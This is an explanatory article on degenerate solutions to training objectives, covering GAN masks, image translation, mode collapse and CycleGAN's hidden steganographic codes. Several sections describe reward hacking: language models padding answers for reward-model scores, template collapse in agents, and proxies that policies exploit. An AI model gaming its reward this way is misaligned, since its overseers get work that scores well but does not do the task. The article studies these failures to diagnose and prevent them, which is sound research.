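# Degenerate solutions to learned and adversarial training objectives

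## What does it mean to satisfy a training objective without doing the task?

A degenerate solution, also called a trivial solution, is a machine-learning model that achieves the best or nearly the best value of its training objective without doing the intended task. The training objective is a number that training raises or lowers, used as a proxy for a task that nobody can specify in full. Degenerate solutions appear mostly where a second model supplies that number, rather than a comparison with correct answers. Researchers have found them in image translation, speech recognition without matched transcripts, agents that learn from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning of language models. The usual symptom is that the output barely changes when the input does.

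### An object finder that copies nothing

Arandjelović and Zisserman (2019), in *Object Discovery with a Copy-Pasting GAN*, wanted a network that could outline the objects in an image without ever seeing a labelled outline. They trained two networks against each other. The generator receives a source image $I_s$ and outputs a mask $m(I_s)$, with one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A fixed formula then blends the source into an unrelated destination image $I_d$:

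$$I_c = m(I_s)\odot I_s + (1-m(I_s))\odot I_d$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the composite $I_c$ shows the source wherever the mask is 1 and the destination wherever it is 0. The discriminator receives either a composite or an untouched image and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the generator to raise that estimate for its composites. A whole chair pasted into a street scene looks more realistic than half a chair, so the generator should have to learn where objects begin and end.

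The generator can avoid the problem altogether by outputting a constant mask. A mask of zeros copies nothing and leaves the destination image unchanged, while a mask of ones copies the entire source image, and both images are real. Networks learn constant outputs easily, and Arandjelović and Zisserman found that without countermeasures their generator always degenerated to a constant output.

Forcing the mask to depend on the source, for example by rewarding high mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another), does not ensure that the mask copies much. Arandjelović and Zisserman point out that a mask equal to the greyscale source image divided by 1,000 carries a great deal of information about the source but copies practically nothing.

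They tested instead whether the mask suits its own source image better than a random one. The anti-shortcut loss takes an irrelevant image $I_i$, applies the mask made for $I_s$ to it, and pastes the result into the same destination to give a second composite $I_a$. The generator then minimises

$$\log(1-D(I_c)) - \log(1-D(I_a))$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate. If the mask is all zeros, both composites equal the destination image and the two terms cancel, so copying nothing gains nothing. If the mask fits a chair in the source, the same outline cuts a meaningless patch from the irrelevant image. $D(I_a)$ drops, $D(I_c)$ stays high, and the loss falls.

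The generator learned to get around this as well, by producing masks of ones with a few zeros along the edges of objects in the source image. The composite looked like the source with faint flaws, while the same mask left obvious lines on any other image, which satisfied the new loss. Arandjelović and Zisserman prevented this by forcing the border of every mask to zero, so that copying the whole source leaves a visible frame.

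The evaluation measured how often the mask matched an object, or a group of objects, on two synthetic datasets: coloured squares over cluttered photographs, and rendered solids on coloured backgrounds. The figures average the best result from each of ten runs.

| Countermeasure | Squares | Rendered solids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Anti-shortcut loss only | 1.6% | 13.9% |
| Border-zeroing only | 51.4% | 64.9% |
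| Both | 95.6% | 97.6% |

The best-point figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. Even with both countermeasures, seven of the ten runs on the rendered solids later lost more than nine-tenths of their peak performance. Part of the difficulty is that the discriminator learns nothing useful if an early generator copies nothing and so never produces an actual composite. Arandjelović and Zisserman therefore also trained it on random cut-and-paste images that did not depend on the generator. On their hardest dataset, rendered chairs over real backgrounds, the method found objects in 40.3% of images. *SS-CPGAN* (2023), a later cut-and-paste method tested on birds and flowers, adds a self-supervised segmentation task to counter the same all-zeros and all-ones masks.

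### Losses, discriminators and rewards

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A loss is a number computed from the network's outputs, and lower is better. Training by gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. The designer's intention affects training only through the loss, the data and the structure of the network.

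In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the loss comes from another network. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the arrangement as a game:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real example, $z$ is random noise and $G(z)$ is the generator's output. The discriminator $D$ makes the expression large by giving real examples a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. The generator makes it small by producing outputs to which $D$ gives a high probability. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity and a discriminator at its best response, this game has exactly one solution, in which the generator's outputs follow the same distribution as the real data and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every example.

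This guarantee covers the outputs as a whole, a property known as distribution matching. That is enough for a generator fed with noise, but a generator that turns photographs into maps has to produce the right map for each photograph, which the theorem does not guarantee. A conditional discriminator, which sees the input alongside the output, can in principle penalise a mismatch, but it needs matched examples to learn from.

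Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of a loss. A policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of each output $y$ for an input $x$. Training samples outputs, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For a language model, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer, and the score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective:

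$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the reward model's average score. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty keeps outputs close to what the reference model would produce, but it doesn't measure whether they do the task, and it can be too weak. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) found that it did not stop an accompaniment model from repeating simple, high-scoring chords.

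Reward models, discriminators and automatic checkers are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that training optimises in place of the intended goal. The survey describes them as compressions, since many different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a weak evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. A degenerate solution is a behaviour that scores at least as well as the intended one without doing the task.

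### Four kinds of degenerate solution

They differ in what happens to the input, and a remedy for one often leaves the others untouched.

- The output ignores the input. The all-zeros mask belongs here, as does a language model that gives one answer to every question because its reward counts agreement among its own samples.
- The output depends on the input but the pairing is wrong. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, trained a system called CycleGAN that sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when it turned photographs into label maps.
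- The output carries the required information in a hidden code. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the same system hid details of the source image in a nearly invisible high-frequency signal.
- The score comes from the form of the reward. If an imitation reward is positive at every step, an agent may loop to collect more of it and never finish the task, a problem that *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls survival bias. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) had already traced such effects to the choice of reward formula.

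An output that ignores the input need not be constant, which makes the failure easy to miss. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained language-model agents whose written reasoning varied from one attempt to the next but followed the same templates whatever the problem. They call this template collapse. The variety of the reasoning $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

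Developers commonly monitor $H(Z\mid X)$, the variety among attempts at one input. It can stay high while $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between input and reasoning, drops to zero.

*RAGEN-2* detects the collapse by checking which prompt in the batch makes each piece of reasoning most probable under the model. If the reasoning ignores its input, this test identifies the correct prompt no more often than chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. A related measure of input dependence had a correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

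A low value on such a test is good evidence that the model ignores its input, but a high value is much weaker evidence that it does the task. Swapped labels, hidden codes and the faint greyscale mask in the copy-pasting GAN all depend heavily on the input too.

### A flawed objective or a failed optimisation

A trained model can end up useless for either of two reasons. The objective may be flawed, so that a bad solution is among its optima and even perfect training may end there. Or the objective may rank the intended behaviour highest, but training ends at a different solution.

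*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) gives a clear example of a flawed objective in a method for learning image features without labels. The network receives two altered versions of one photograph, and the loss falls as its descriptions of them become more similar. The network can therefore minimize the loss by giving every photograph the same description. The method normally treats one of the two descriptions as fixed during each update, a step called stop-gradient. The paper reports that without this step, the loss quickly reached −1, its lowest possible value, and accuracy on the ImageNet image collection fell to 0.1%, which is chance.

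*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of failed optimisation. To teach language models to admit when they are stuck, it sets a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value $c$ for a safe fallback such as declining to answer. It first tests this reward on a small network in mazes that all have a route to the goal and a safe square close to the start. With $c = 0.4$, always reaching the goal earns 1 and always retreating to the safe square earns 0.4, so the objective ranks the two correctly. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms nevertheless reached a 100% fallback rate within a few updates and stopped solving mazes.

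Arora and colleagues explain the trap through the gradient. As the probability $p$ of one outcome approaches 1, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, and a policy that almost always retreats receives almost no push towards the goal. Lowering the fallback reward was a delicate remedy: with one of the algorithms, $c = 0.1$ drove fallback towards zero, $c = 0.2$ kept some success but soon stalled, and every tested value from 0.3 upwards led to collapse. They replaced the expected reward with

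$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. Certain success is still the best possible result, but the logarithms keep the gradient from vanishing near the useless policies. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and cost 3.1 percentage points of success, compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

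In mode collapse, a GAN's generator produces only one or a few kinds of output although the real examples are varied. This happens even though Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the objective's only optimum is a generator that matches the real data distribution. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) offers one explanation. The theorem assumes that the discriminator is fully optimized against each generator. If the generator is instead fully optimized against a fixed discriminator, it does best by always producing the single output that the discriminator rates most real. Training that updates both networks in small steps often behaves like this second case.

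*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) proved that the original GAN loss, computed on a finite set of examples, has exponentially many bad basins that look like mode collapse. A paired loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one, has none. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two losses on a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image. Models trained with the original loss produced 693 of them, and models trained with the paired loss produced all 1,000, when both runs also penalised steep discriminator gradients on real and generated images. When the penalty applied only to real images, both runs diverged, so removing the bad basins did not by itself make training reliable.

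One can tell whether the objective is at fault by comparing the score the intended behaviour would get with the collapsed model's score. In the mazes, the intended behaviour would score 1 and the collapsed model scores 0.4, so the objective is sound. In the copy-pasting GAN, a perfect cut-out can at best reduce the discriminator to chance, and an all-zeros mask does the same, so the objective is flawed. The comparison is harder while a discriminator is still learning, because the scores keep changing.

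Fixing a flawed objective requires new information or a restriction, such as matched examples, an extra loss or an architecture that cannot express the trivial solution. A better optimiser would only reach that solution sooner. A stalled run needs a better path to an optimum that already exists, which can come from reshaping the loss or changing the starting point or update schedule.

Some systems need changes to both the objective and the training process. Zhu and colleagues note that infinitely many mappings between two image collections produce the same output distribution, and that in practice adversarial training alone often collapses before it finds any of them. Template collapse also involves both problems. When all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the task provides almost no gradient. The KL penalty and a bonus for varied output then dominate training, and they push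 the model in the same way for every prompt. *RAGEN-2* reports that training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards improved performance and made outputs depend more on the input.

By the strict definition, a degenerate solution scores well on the objective without doing the task, which is possible only if the objective is flawed. A model whose training has stalled doesn't meet this definition because its score is mediocre. Researchers use "degenerate" for both cases, since the resulting models can look identical.

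### Overfitting and reward hacking

An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same kind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes overfitting from shortcuts, which work on fresh examples but fail when conditions change. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass beneath them has learned a shortcut. It labels most ordinary photographs correctly but fails when the cow is on a beach. A degenerate solution is further from the intended one. The all-zeros mask marks no object even in the training images, but it scores as well on new images as on those. Neither a held-out test set scored by the same objective nor more data of the same kind will reveal the failure.

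Reward hacking is the more closely related concept. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition needs a threshold for poor performance, which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets at the performance of a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour before optimisation. In its traffic example, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while merging cars stand still. The true reward ends up below that of typical human driving.

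Degenerate solutions to flawed objectives are an extreme form of reward hacking. A language model that pads its answers to raise its score from a reward model is hacking the reward, but it may still answer the question. A model that returns the same text to every prompt is no longer doing the task. Stalled runs are not reward hacking, because their proxy score is not high either.

Skalse and colleagues also proved a limit on how much better proxies can help. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if the proxy is constant, so training has nothing to optimise, or the true reward is constant, so it cannot fall. Any useful proxy therefore has some policy that exploits it, and preventing exploitation depends partly on limiting which policies training can reach.

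## Why can a generator fool a discriminator while ignoring its input?

Distribution matching tests only the outputs as a whole, so a generator can pair inputs with outputs in any way, or ignore the inputs, without scoring worse. The mathematics of the original GAN makes this precise.

### What the discriminator measures

Let $p_{\text{data}}(y)$ be the distribution of real targets, such as photographs, and $p_G(y)$ the distribution of the generator's outputs. If the generator translates inputs $x$, its output distribution is an average over them:

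$$p_G(y)=\sum_x p(x)\,p_G(y\mid x)$$

For a fixed generator, the discriminator maximises

$$\sum_y \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(y)\log D(y)+p_G(y)\log(1-D(y))\,\big]$$

It can choose $D(y)$ separately for each $y$, so each term has the form $a\log D+b\log(1-D)$. The derivative, $a/D-b/(1-D)$, is zero at $D=a/(a+b)$, which gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+p_G(y)}$$

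Goodfellow and colleagues put this back into the objective to find what the generator minimises when the discriminator is perfect:

$$C(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares each of them with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{m(y)}+\tfrac12\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}$$

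It is 0 only when the distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2\approx0.693$ nats (using natural logarithms) when they do not overlap.

$C(G)$ depends on the input $x$ only through an average over all inputs. Two generators with the same overall output distribution therefore get the same score, even if they map the same input to different outputs. Only one output distribution is optimal, but many generators can produce it. With ten equally likely inputs and ten distinct targets, all 3,628,800 one-to-one assignments get a perfect score, although only one is correct.

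### Two inputs and two targets

Suppose a network must turn sketches into photographs, and there are only two equally likely sketches, a shoe and a handbag, each with one correct photograph. The table gives the divergence for four generators, first when the discriminator receives only the photograph and then when it also receives the sketch.

| Generator | Photograph only | Sketch and photograph |
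|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped map | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ignores the sketch, picks a photograph at random | 0 | 0.216 |
| Always produces the shoe | 0.216 | 0.347 |

The first three generators all produce half shoes and half handbags, exactly like the real photographs, so the first discriminator cannot separate them. The constant generator produces shoes with probability 1. The average of its distribution and the real one is ¾ shoes and ¼ handbags, so

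$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12\log\tfrac23+\tfrac12\log 2\Big]+\tfrac12\log\tfrac43=\tfrac34\log\tfrac43\approx0.216$$

A constant output is therefore not an optimum, even when the discriminator doesn't see the input. The optimal discriminator gives the shoe photograph a probability of ⅓ and the missing handbag photograph a probability of 1, so the generator could lower its loss by producing some handbags. A run that ends with one image for every input has failed to minimise that loss. The copy-pasting GAN was different because its finished composites varied with the photographs under the mask, even though the mask itself was constant.

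When the discriminator receives the input too, the same derivation applies to pairs. *Adversarially Learned Inference* (2016) proves this for a system whose discriminator judges an image together with its internal code: the generator's loss reaches its minimum only if the two joint distributions are equal. In translation, real and generated pairs draw their inputs from the same distribution $p(x)$, so the divergence between the pairs is an average over inputs:

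$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{pairs}}=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_G(y\mid x)\big)$$

Each input now contributes its own penalty. The swapped map is wrong for both sketches and receives the maximum penalty, 0.693, on each. The random generator produces an even mixture for each sketch, but the data have a single answer, so its penalty on each is 0.216, by the calculation above with the two distributions exchanged. The constant generator's penalty is zero on the shoe and 0.693 on the handbag, an average of 0.347.

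### The pix2pix experiments

In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) measured the difference on real images with pix2pix, an early general-purpose image translator. For this test they used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or building. The generator received a label map and had to produce the photograph.

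The discriminator received either the photograph alone or the photograph with its label map, depending on the version. Some versions also had an L1 loss with a weight of 100. This loss is the average absolute difference between the generated photograph and the true photograph for that map.

A segmentation network trained on real Cityscapes photographs labeled every pixel of the generated ones, and these labels were used to score the results. Per-pixel accuracy is the share of pixels where the network's label matched the label in the original map. A sharp photograph of the wrong street scores badly, and so does a faithful but blurred one. Class overlap compares the predicted and true regions for each type of object and averages over the types, so large areas such as road count for less than in per-pixel accuracy.

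| Training loss | Per-pixel accuracy | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional GAN | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| L1 only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Conditional GAN | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| L1 and unconditional GAN | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| L1 and conditional GAN | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The unconditional generator produced nearly the same image for every label map. Its accuracy of 0.22 probably reflects the similar layout of most street scenes, since its class overlap was almost zero. The objective did not penalise the generator for ignoring the label map, and training also failed to produce the variety that the objective did reward.

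Either the conditional discriminator or the L1 loss fixes this, because both use the true pairing. In the sketch example, if the two photographs are a distance $d$ apart, the L1 loss is 0 for the correct mapping, $d$ for the swapped mapping and $d/2$ for the random and constant generators. But when several photographs would fit one input, the generator minimises the L1 loss by predicting the median of the possible values for each pixel, which gives blurred edges and greyish colours. An unconditional discriminator can correct the blur while the L1 loss enforces the pairing, which explains why that combination scored almost as well as the full system.

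The gap between 0.64 and 0.66 is too small to rank the two. The full system scored 0.55 in another of the paper's comparisons, which Isola and colleagues attribute to a larger batch size and random variation between runs.

On the reverse task, turning photographs into label maps, L1 alone scored 0.86, the conditional GAN alone 0.74, and the two combined 0.83. The conditional GAN's maps looked convincing at a glance but contained many small invented objects. A photograph largely determines its label map, so a discriminator had little blur to correct.

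Both repairs therefore need paired data, which unrelated collections of maps and photographs don't provide. An L1 loss needs the true photograph for each map, and a conditional discriminator needs real map and photograph pairs. A speech recogniser trained on audio and unrelated text has the same problem, and can output common phoneme sequences whatever the audio contains.

### Discriminators that ignore the condition

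The proof for pairs assumes a discriminator that makes full use of its input. In *Are conditional GANs explicitly conditional?*, Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport (2021) tested whether the pix2pix discriminator does this. They trained the system on Cityscapes, froze the generator and let the discriminator converge. When they then paired real photographs from the validation set with shuffled label maps, the discriminator classified 99.9% of the mismatched pairs as real.

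This is consistent with the theory, which determines the optimal discriminator only on pairs that the data or the generator produce. During training, the discriminator receives real photographs with their own maps and generated photographs with the maps that produced them. If the generated photographs look even slightly artificial, the discriminator can separate the two groups by realism alone and never has to learn whether a photograph matches its map. It would have to learn this if the generator produced perfectly realistic photographs of the wrong street.

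The L1 loss may also have hidden the problem. Boulahbal and colleagues kept it from the original system, and it already held the outputs close to their label maps, which left the discriminator few mismatches to learn from. In the earlier experiments without L1, giving the discriminator the label map raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.57, so the discriminator did use the map to some extent.

Their remedy is to show the discriminator mismatched pairs and label them fake. If $\tilde{x}$ is an input taken from another example, the discriminator also maximises

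$$\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\tilde{x},y))]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\tilde{x},G(x)))]$$

The first term covers real photographs paired with the wrong map, and the second covers generated photographs paired with the wrong map. After this change, the discriminator rejected mismatched real pairs 91.9% of the time. The anti-shortcut loss in the copy-pasting GAN uses a similar comparison with an irrelevant image.

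The generator improved as well, though on Cityscapes it mostly learned faster. After 163,000 training steps its class overlap was 24.5%, against 14.7% for ordinary pix2pix, but after 595,000 steps the figures were 28.3% and 26.4%. The method also helped BigGAN, which generates images of a requested class. The share of its images that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class rose from 86.5% to 92.0%. In estimating depth from a photograph, the average error over six runs fell from 0.352 to 0.304 on a logarithmic scale. The method needs no data beyond the original pairs, which it shuffles.

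Conditional generators still collapse in recent work. In *Genome-to-Image Translation*, Huynh, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate microscope images of *E. coli* from a strain's genome and the antibiotic applied to the bacteria. They had 167,356 images of single cells, but from only 22 strains. With the adversarial loss alone, the generator produced entirely black images. After they added a pixel-level reconstruction loss, it produced the same "average colony" image for every strain and antibiotic. The collapse ended when they gave the genome and the antibiotic to the discriminator as well.

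The reconstruction loss probably had less effect here than in pix2pix because a genome and a drug determine little about the pixels of any particular cell. Thousands of images share the same condition, and the best single guess for all of them is close to their average. In the final design, the reconstruction branch also receives the real image, so it can reproduce that image without using the genome.

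Huynh and colleagues report these failures from preliminary training, not from a controlled comparison of losses. They found some evidence that the final images carry information about the condition. Adding the images to a small training set helped a classifier recognise resistant bacteria under all three antibiotics. The gains were smaller and depended on the drug when the test strains were new to the classifier.

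If the condition $x$ carries no information about the output $y$, then $p(y\mid x)=p(y)$, and a generator that ignores $x$ and samples from $p(y)$ is optimal even against a perfect conditional discriminator. *Template Collapse and Information-Theoretic Limits in Camera rPPG Pulse Morphology Restoration* (2026) describes such a case in models that try to recover the detailed shape of a person's pulse wave from face video. A contrastive loss, which falls when a network can distinguish classes of signal, converged to its chance value in all six variants tested. The paper treats detecting collapse as a separate problem from preventing it because the standard remedies rely on the condition carrying usable information.

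### Generators that ignore their noise

A generator can also fail in the opposite way, by following its input but ignoring the random noise that should make its outputs vary. One label map can match many photographs, with different cars, colours and weather. Isola and colleagues initially gave pix2pix a noise vector, but the generator learned to ignore it. They then used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, during both training and testing, but the outputs still varied only slightly.

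Training sets usually contain only one photograph per map, so a conditional discriminator never receives two correct outputs for the same input. If it were trained on many real photographs for each map, it would penalise a generator that always produced the same one. The L1 loss also discourages variation, because any departure from the median raises the expected loss. With only one photograph per map, a generator that ignores its noise can therefore be at or near the optimum.

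*Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) changed the objective so that the generator has to use the noise. In its system, BicycleGAN, an encoder tries to recover the noise vector from the generated image, and the loss penalizes the generator for every error. The encoder also compresses the true photograph into a short code, and the generator has to rebuild the photograph from that code and the input.

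They tested it on turning maps into satellite images. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between two outputs for the same map, and realism as how often people mistook a generated image for a real one.

| System | Diversity | Mistaken for real |
|---|---|---|
| pix2pix with noise | 0.013 | 27.9% |
| True image encoded, code left unconstrained | 0.204 | 13.6% |
| Noise recovery only | 0.090 | 29.2% |
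| BicycleGAN | 0.110 | 34.3% |

The second row shows why diversity alone is a poor target. That version never learned to handle randomly drawn codes, and much of the variety in its output consisted of visible flaws.

The version with noise recovery only closely matches the theory. It had no paired L1 loss, and its discriminator, like every other in the comparison, did not receive the input map. Noise recovery can make a generator use its noise without making it use its input, so nothing in the objective tied the output to the map. About 15% of the outputs were the same image regardless of the map, and the diversity figure excludes those images.

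Noise recovery also has a degenerate solution. Zhu and colleagues found that training the generator and encoder together on the noise-recovery loss encouraged them to hide the noise in the image without producing meaningful variation. They therefore used the loss to update only the generator.

Gonzalez-Garcia, van de Weijer and Bengio (2018), in *Image-to-image translation for cross-domain disentanglement*, also recovered the noise from the output, and dropped the L1 loss on the translated image because it works against variety. They gave the discriminator the input but did not rely on the discriminator to keep the translation faithful. They warned that the encoder could still give different content the same representation. To prevent this, they trained the network to rebuild each image from its own private features and the shared features of its partner in the other domain, which again requires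 paired images.

A simpler approach is to reward the generator directly when different noise gives different outputs. *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that this reward restores variety but becomes harmful if its weight is too high. At a weight of 20, diversity reached 0.20, but the images became visibly less realistic, and their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose to 191.

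The problem also occurs outside image translation. *Time-Varying Audio Effect Modeling by End-to-End Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a network that imitates audio effects and uses random initial states to vary how the effect changes over time. The input audio determined so much of the output that the generator ignored those states. Two standard techniques for stabilising GANs made training harder without helping, so the method adds a term that penalises collapse directly.

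The benefit of such terms depends on the rest of the training setup. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026), a loss that penalizes the generator for mapping many noise vectors to the same output raised coverage, a measure of variety within each class, from 0.637 to 0.731 on small labelled images. When training also used adaptive data augmentation, which alters the images the discriminator receives, the loss barely changed coverage.

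Models trained without a discriminator can also lose variety. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The images kept the structure specified by the input mask, but their colours and textures converged on a narrow range.

### Tumours and headlights that were not in the source

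The examples so far assume that the real targets, as a set, are the correct outputs for the inputs. In unpaired data, the collections of inputs and targets may differ in content, and then the correct map is no longer optimal for the training objective.

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) demonstrated this with brain scans, translating between Flair and T1, two types of MRI scan that show the same tissue with different contrast. Suppose half of the source scans contain a tumour and none of the target scans do. If each scan is classed only as healthy or tumorous, a faithful translator produces tumours in half of its outputs, and the divergence from the target scans is 0.216, the same as for the constant shoe. A translator that erases every tumour has a divergence of 0, so training favours it even though it is dangerous.

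Cohen and colleagues used 1,700 slices of synthetic brain scans, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 aside for testing. They trained 33 models: a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN and a plain L1 model at each of eleven proportions of tumours in the target set, from 0% to 100%. In place of a doctor, they used a classifier with 80% accuracy to judge whether each translated scan showed a tumour.

With CycleGAN, more scans were classified as tumorous as the proportion of target scans with tumours rose. The model removed tumours when no target scans had them and added tumours when all of them did, even though CycleGAN also penalises a failure to recover the source image. The conditional GAN kept the diagnosis more stable, but its pixel error changed with the proportion of tumours, and the tumours in its images grew visibly larger as that proportion rose. The L1 model was the most consistent, failing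 mainly on tumours when its training set contained none. When trained only on scans with tumours, it could still translate healthy scans, probably because scans with tumours also contain healthy tissue.

Only CycleGAN had to map a balanced source onto an unbalanced target. The conditional GAN and the L1 model need matched pairs, so the proportion of tumours changed in their source and target sets together. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of mismatched collections, although CycleGAN's errors are in the direction the theory predicts. Cohen and colleagues advised against using translated scans for diagnosis, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

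Paired training reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, judged pix2pix more stable than CycleGAN but found that pix2pix had probably also produced some false features. This may happen when the discriminator has learned to detect a feature, such as a tumour, that is more common in one domain. The review suggests an additional reconstruction loss on the regions annotated as containing the feature.

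*Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) found the same problem in translating daytime driving scenes to night. Lit headlights and traffic signals are common in night photographs, so a discriminator treats them as part of the night style, and the generator adds them where the source has no car or signal. Developers use such images, with the original daytime labels, to train object detectors for night driving. An invented tail light in an area labelled as background trains the detector to treat tail lights as background.

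One image-translation method gives the discriminator a second output that labels each pixel by object type. One loss penalizes the generator when this output finds a vehicle or traffic light outside the annotated boxes, and another pushes the internal features of those pixels away from those of real objects. On the BDD100K driving dataset, the method improved detection accuracy by 15.5%, and by 31.7% for classes such as traffic lights that earlier translators often invented. These figures measure the detector's accuracy, not the number of invented objects. The method needs boxes around the objects in the daytime images, which provide information about each source image that unpaired data lack.

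## Does requiring the input to be recoverable force a faithful translation?

Without matched pairs, nobody can compare a translated image with the correct one. Cycle consistency instead uses a second network to translate the output back, and the loss measures how far the result is from the original input. This penalises a translator that discards its input, but one that matches inputs to the wrong outputs can still get a low loss if the second network reverses the matching. When the target images hold less information than the source images, the loss also rewards the networks for hiding the missing details in the output.

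### The CycleGAN objective

CycleGAN trains two generators at once. With aerial photographs as domain $X$ and maps as domain $Y$, $G$ turns photographs into maps and $F$ turns maps into photographs. Each generator has its own discriminator, and the objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)$$

The first term trains $G$ to produce outputs that $D_Y$ cannot tell from real maps, and the second does the same for $F$ and real photographs. Neither discriminator receives the input image. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms in these two terms with squared errors, which made training more stable. The third term is the cycle loss:

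$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_x\|F(G(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}_y\|G(F(y))-y\|_1$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_1$ stands for the sum of absolute pixel differences. The weight $\lambda$ was 10 in all their experiments.

Suppose $G$ gives two photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the same map $z$. $F$ can return only one photograph for $z$, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|F(z)-x_1\|_1+\|F(z)-x_2\|_1\ge\|x_1-x_2\|_1$$

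The cycle loss can therefore reach zero only if $G$ gives different inputs different outputs. A constant generator has a high cycle loss, since $F$ can at best return the pixel-by-pixel median of all the photographs. A generator that picks realistic maps at random fails too, because its output contains no information about $x$.

A wrong pairing passes. With the two sketches and two photographs of the earlier example, $G$ can swap the items and $F$ can swap them back, and all three terms are at their minimum. With $n$ inputs and $n$ targets there are $n!$ one-to-one pairings, and $F$ can be the exact inverse of any of them. More generally, take a perfect pair $G$ and $F$, and let $\pi$ be any invertible rearrangement of the target images that leaves their overall distribution unchanged. Replace $G$ by $\pi\circ G$ and $F$ by $F\circ\pi^{-1}$. Then

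$$F(\pi^{-1}(\pi(G(x))))=F(G(x))=x$$

and the new pair gets the same score as the old one. The cycle loss does not remove a single one of the $n!$ pairings. The swapped labels for trees and buildings are a case of this, and Zhu and colleagues thought that correcting them might require some labelled data.

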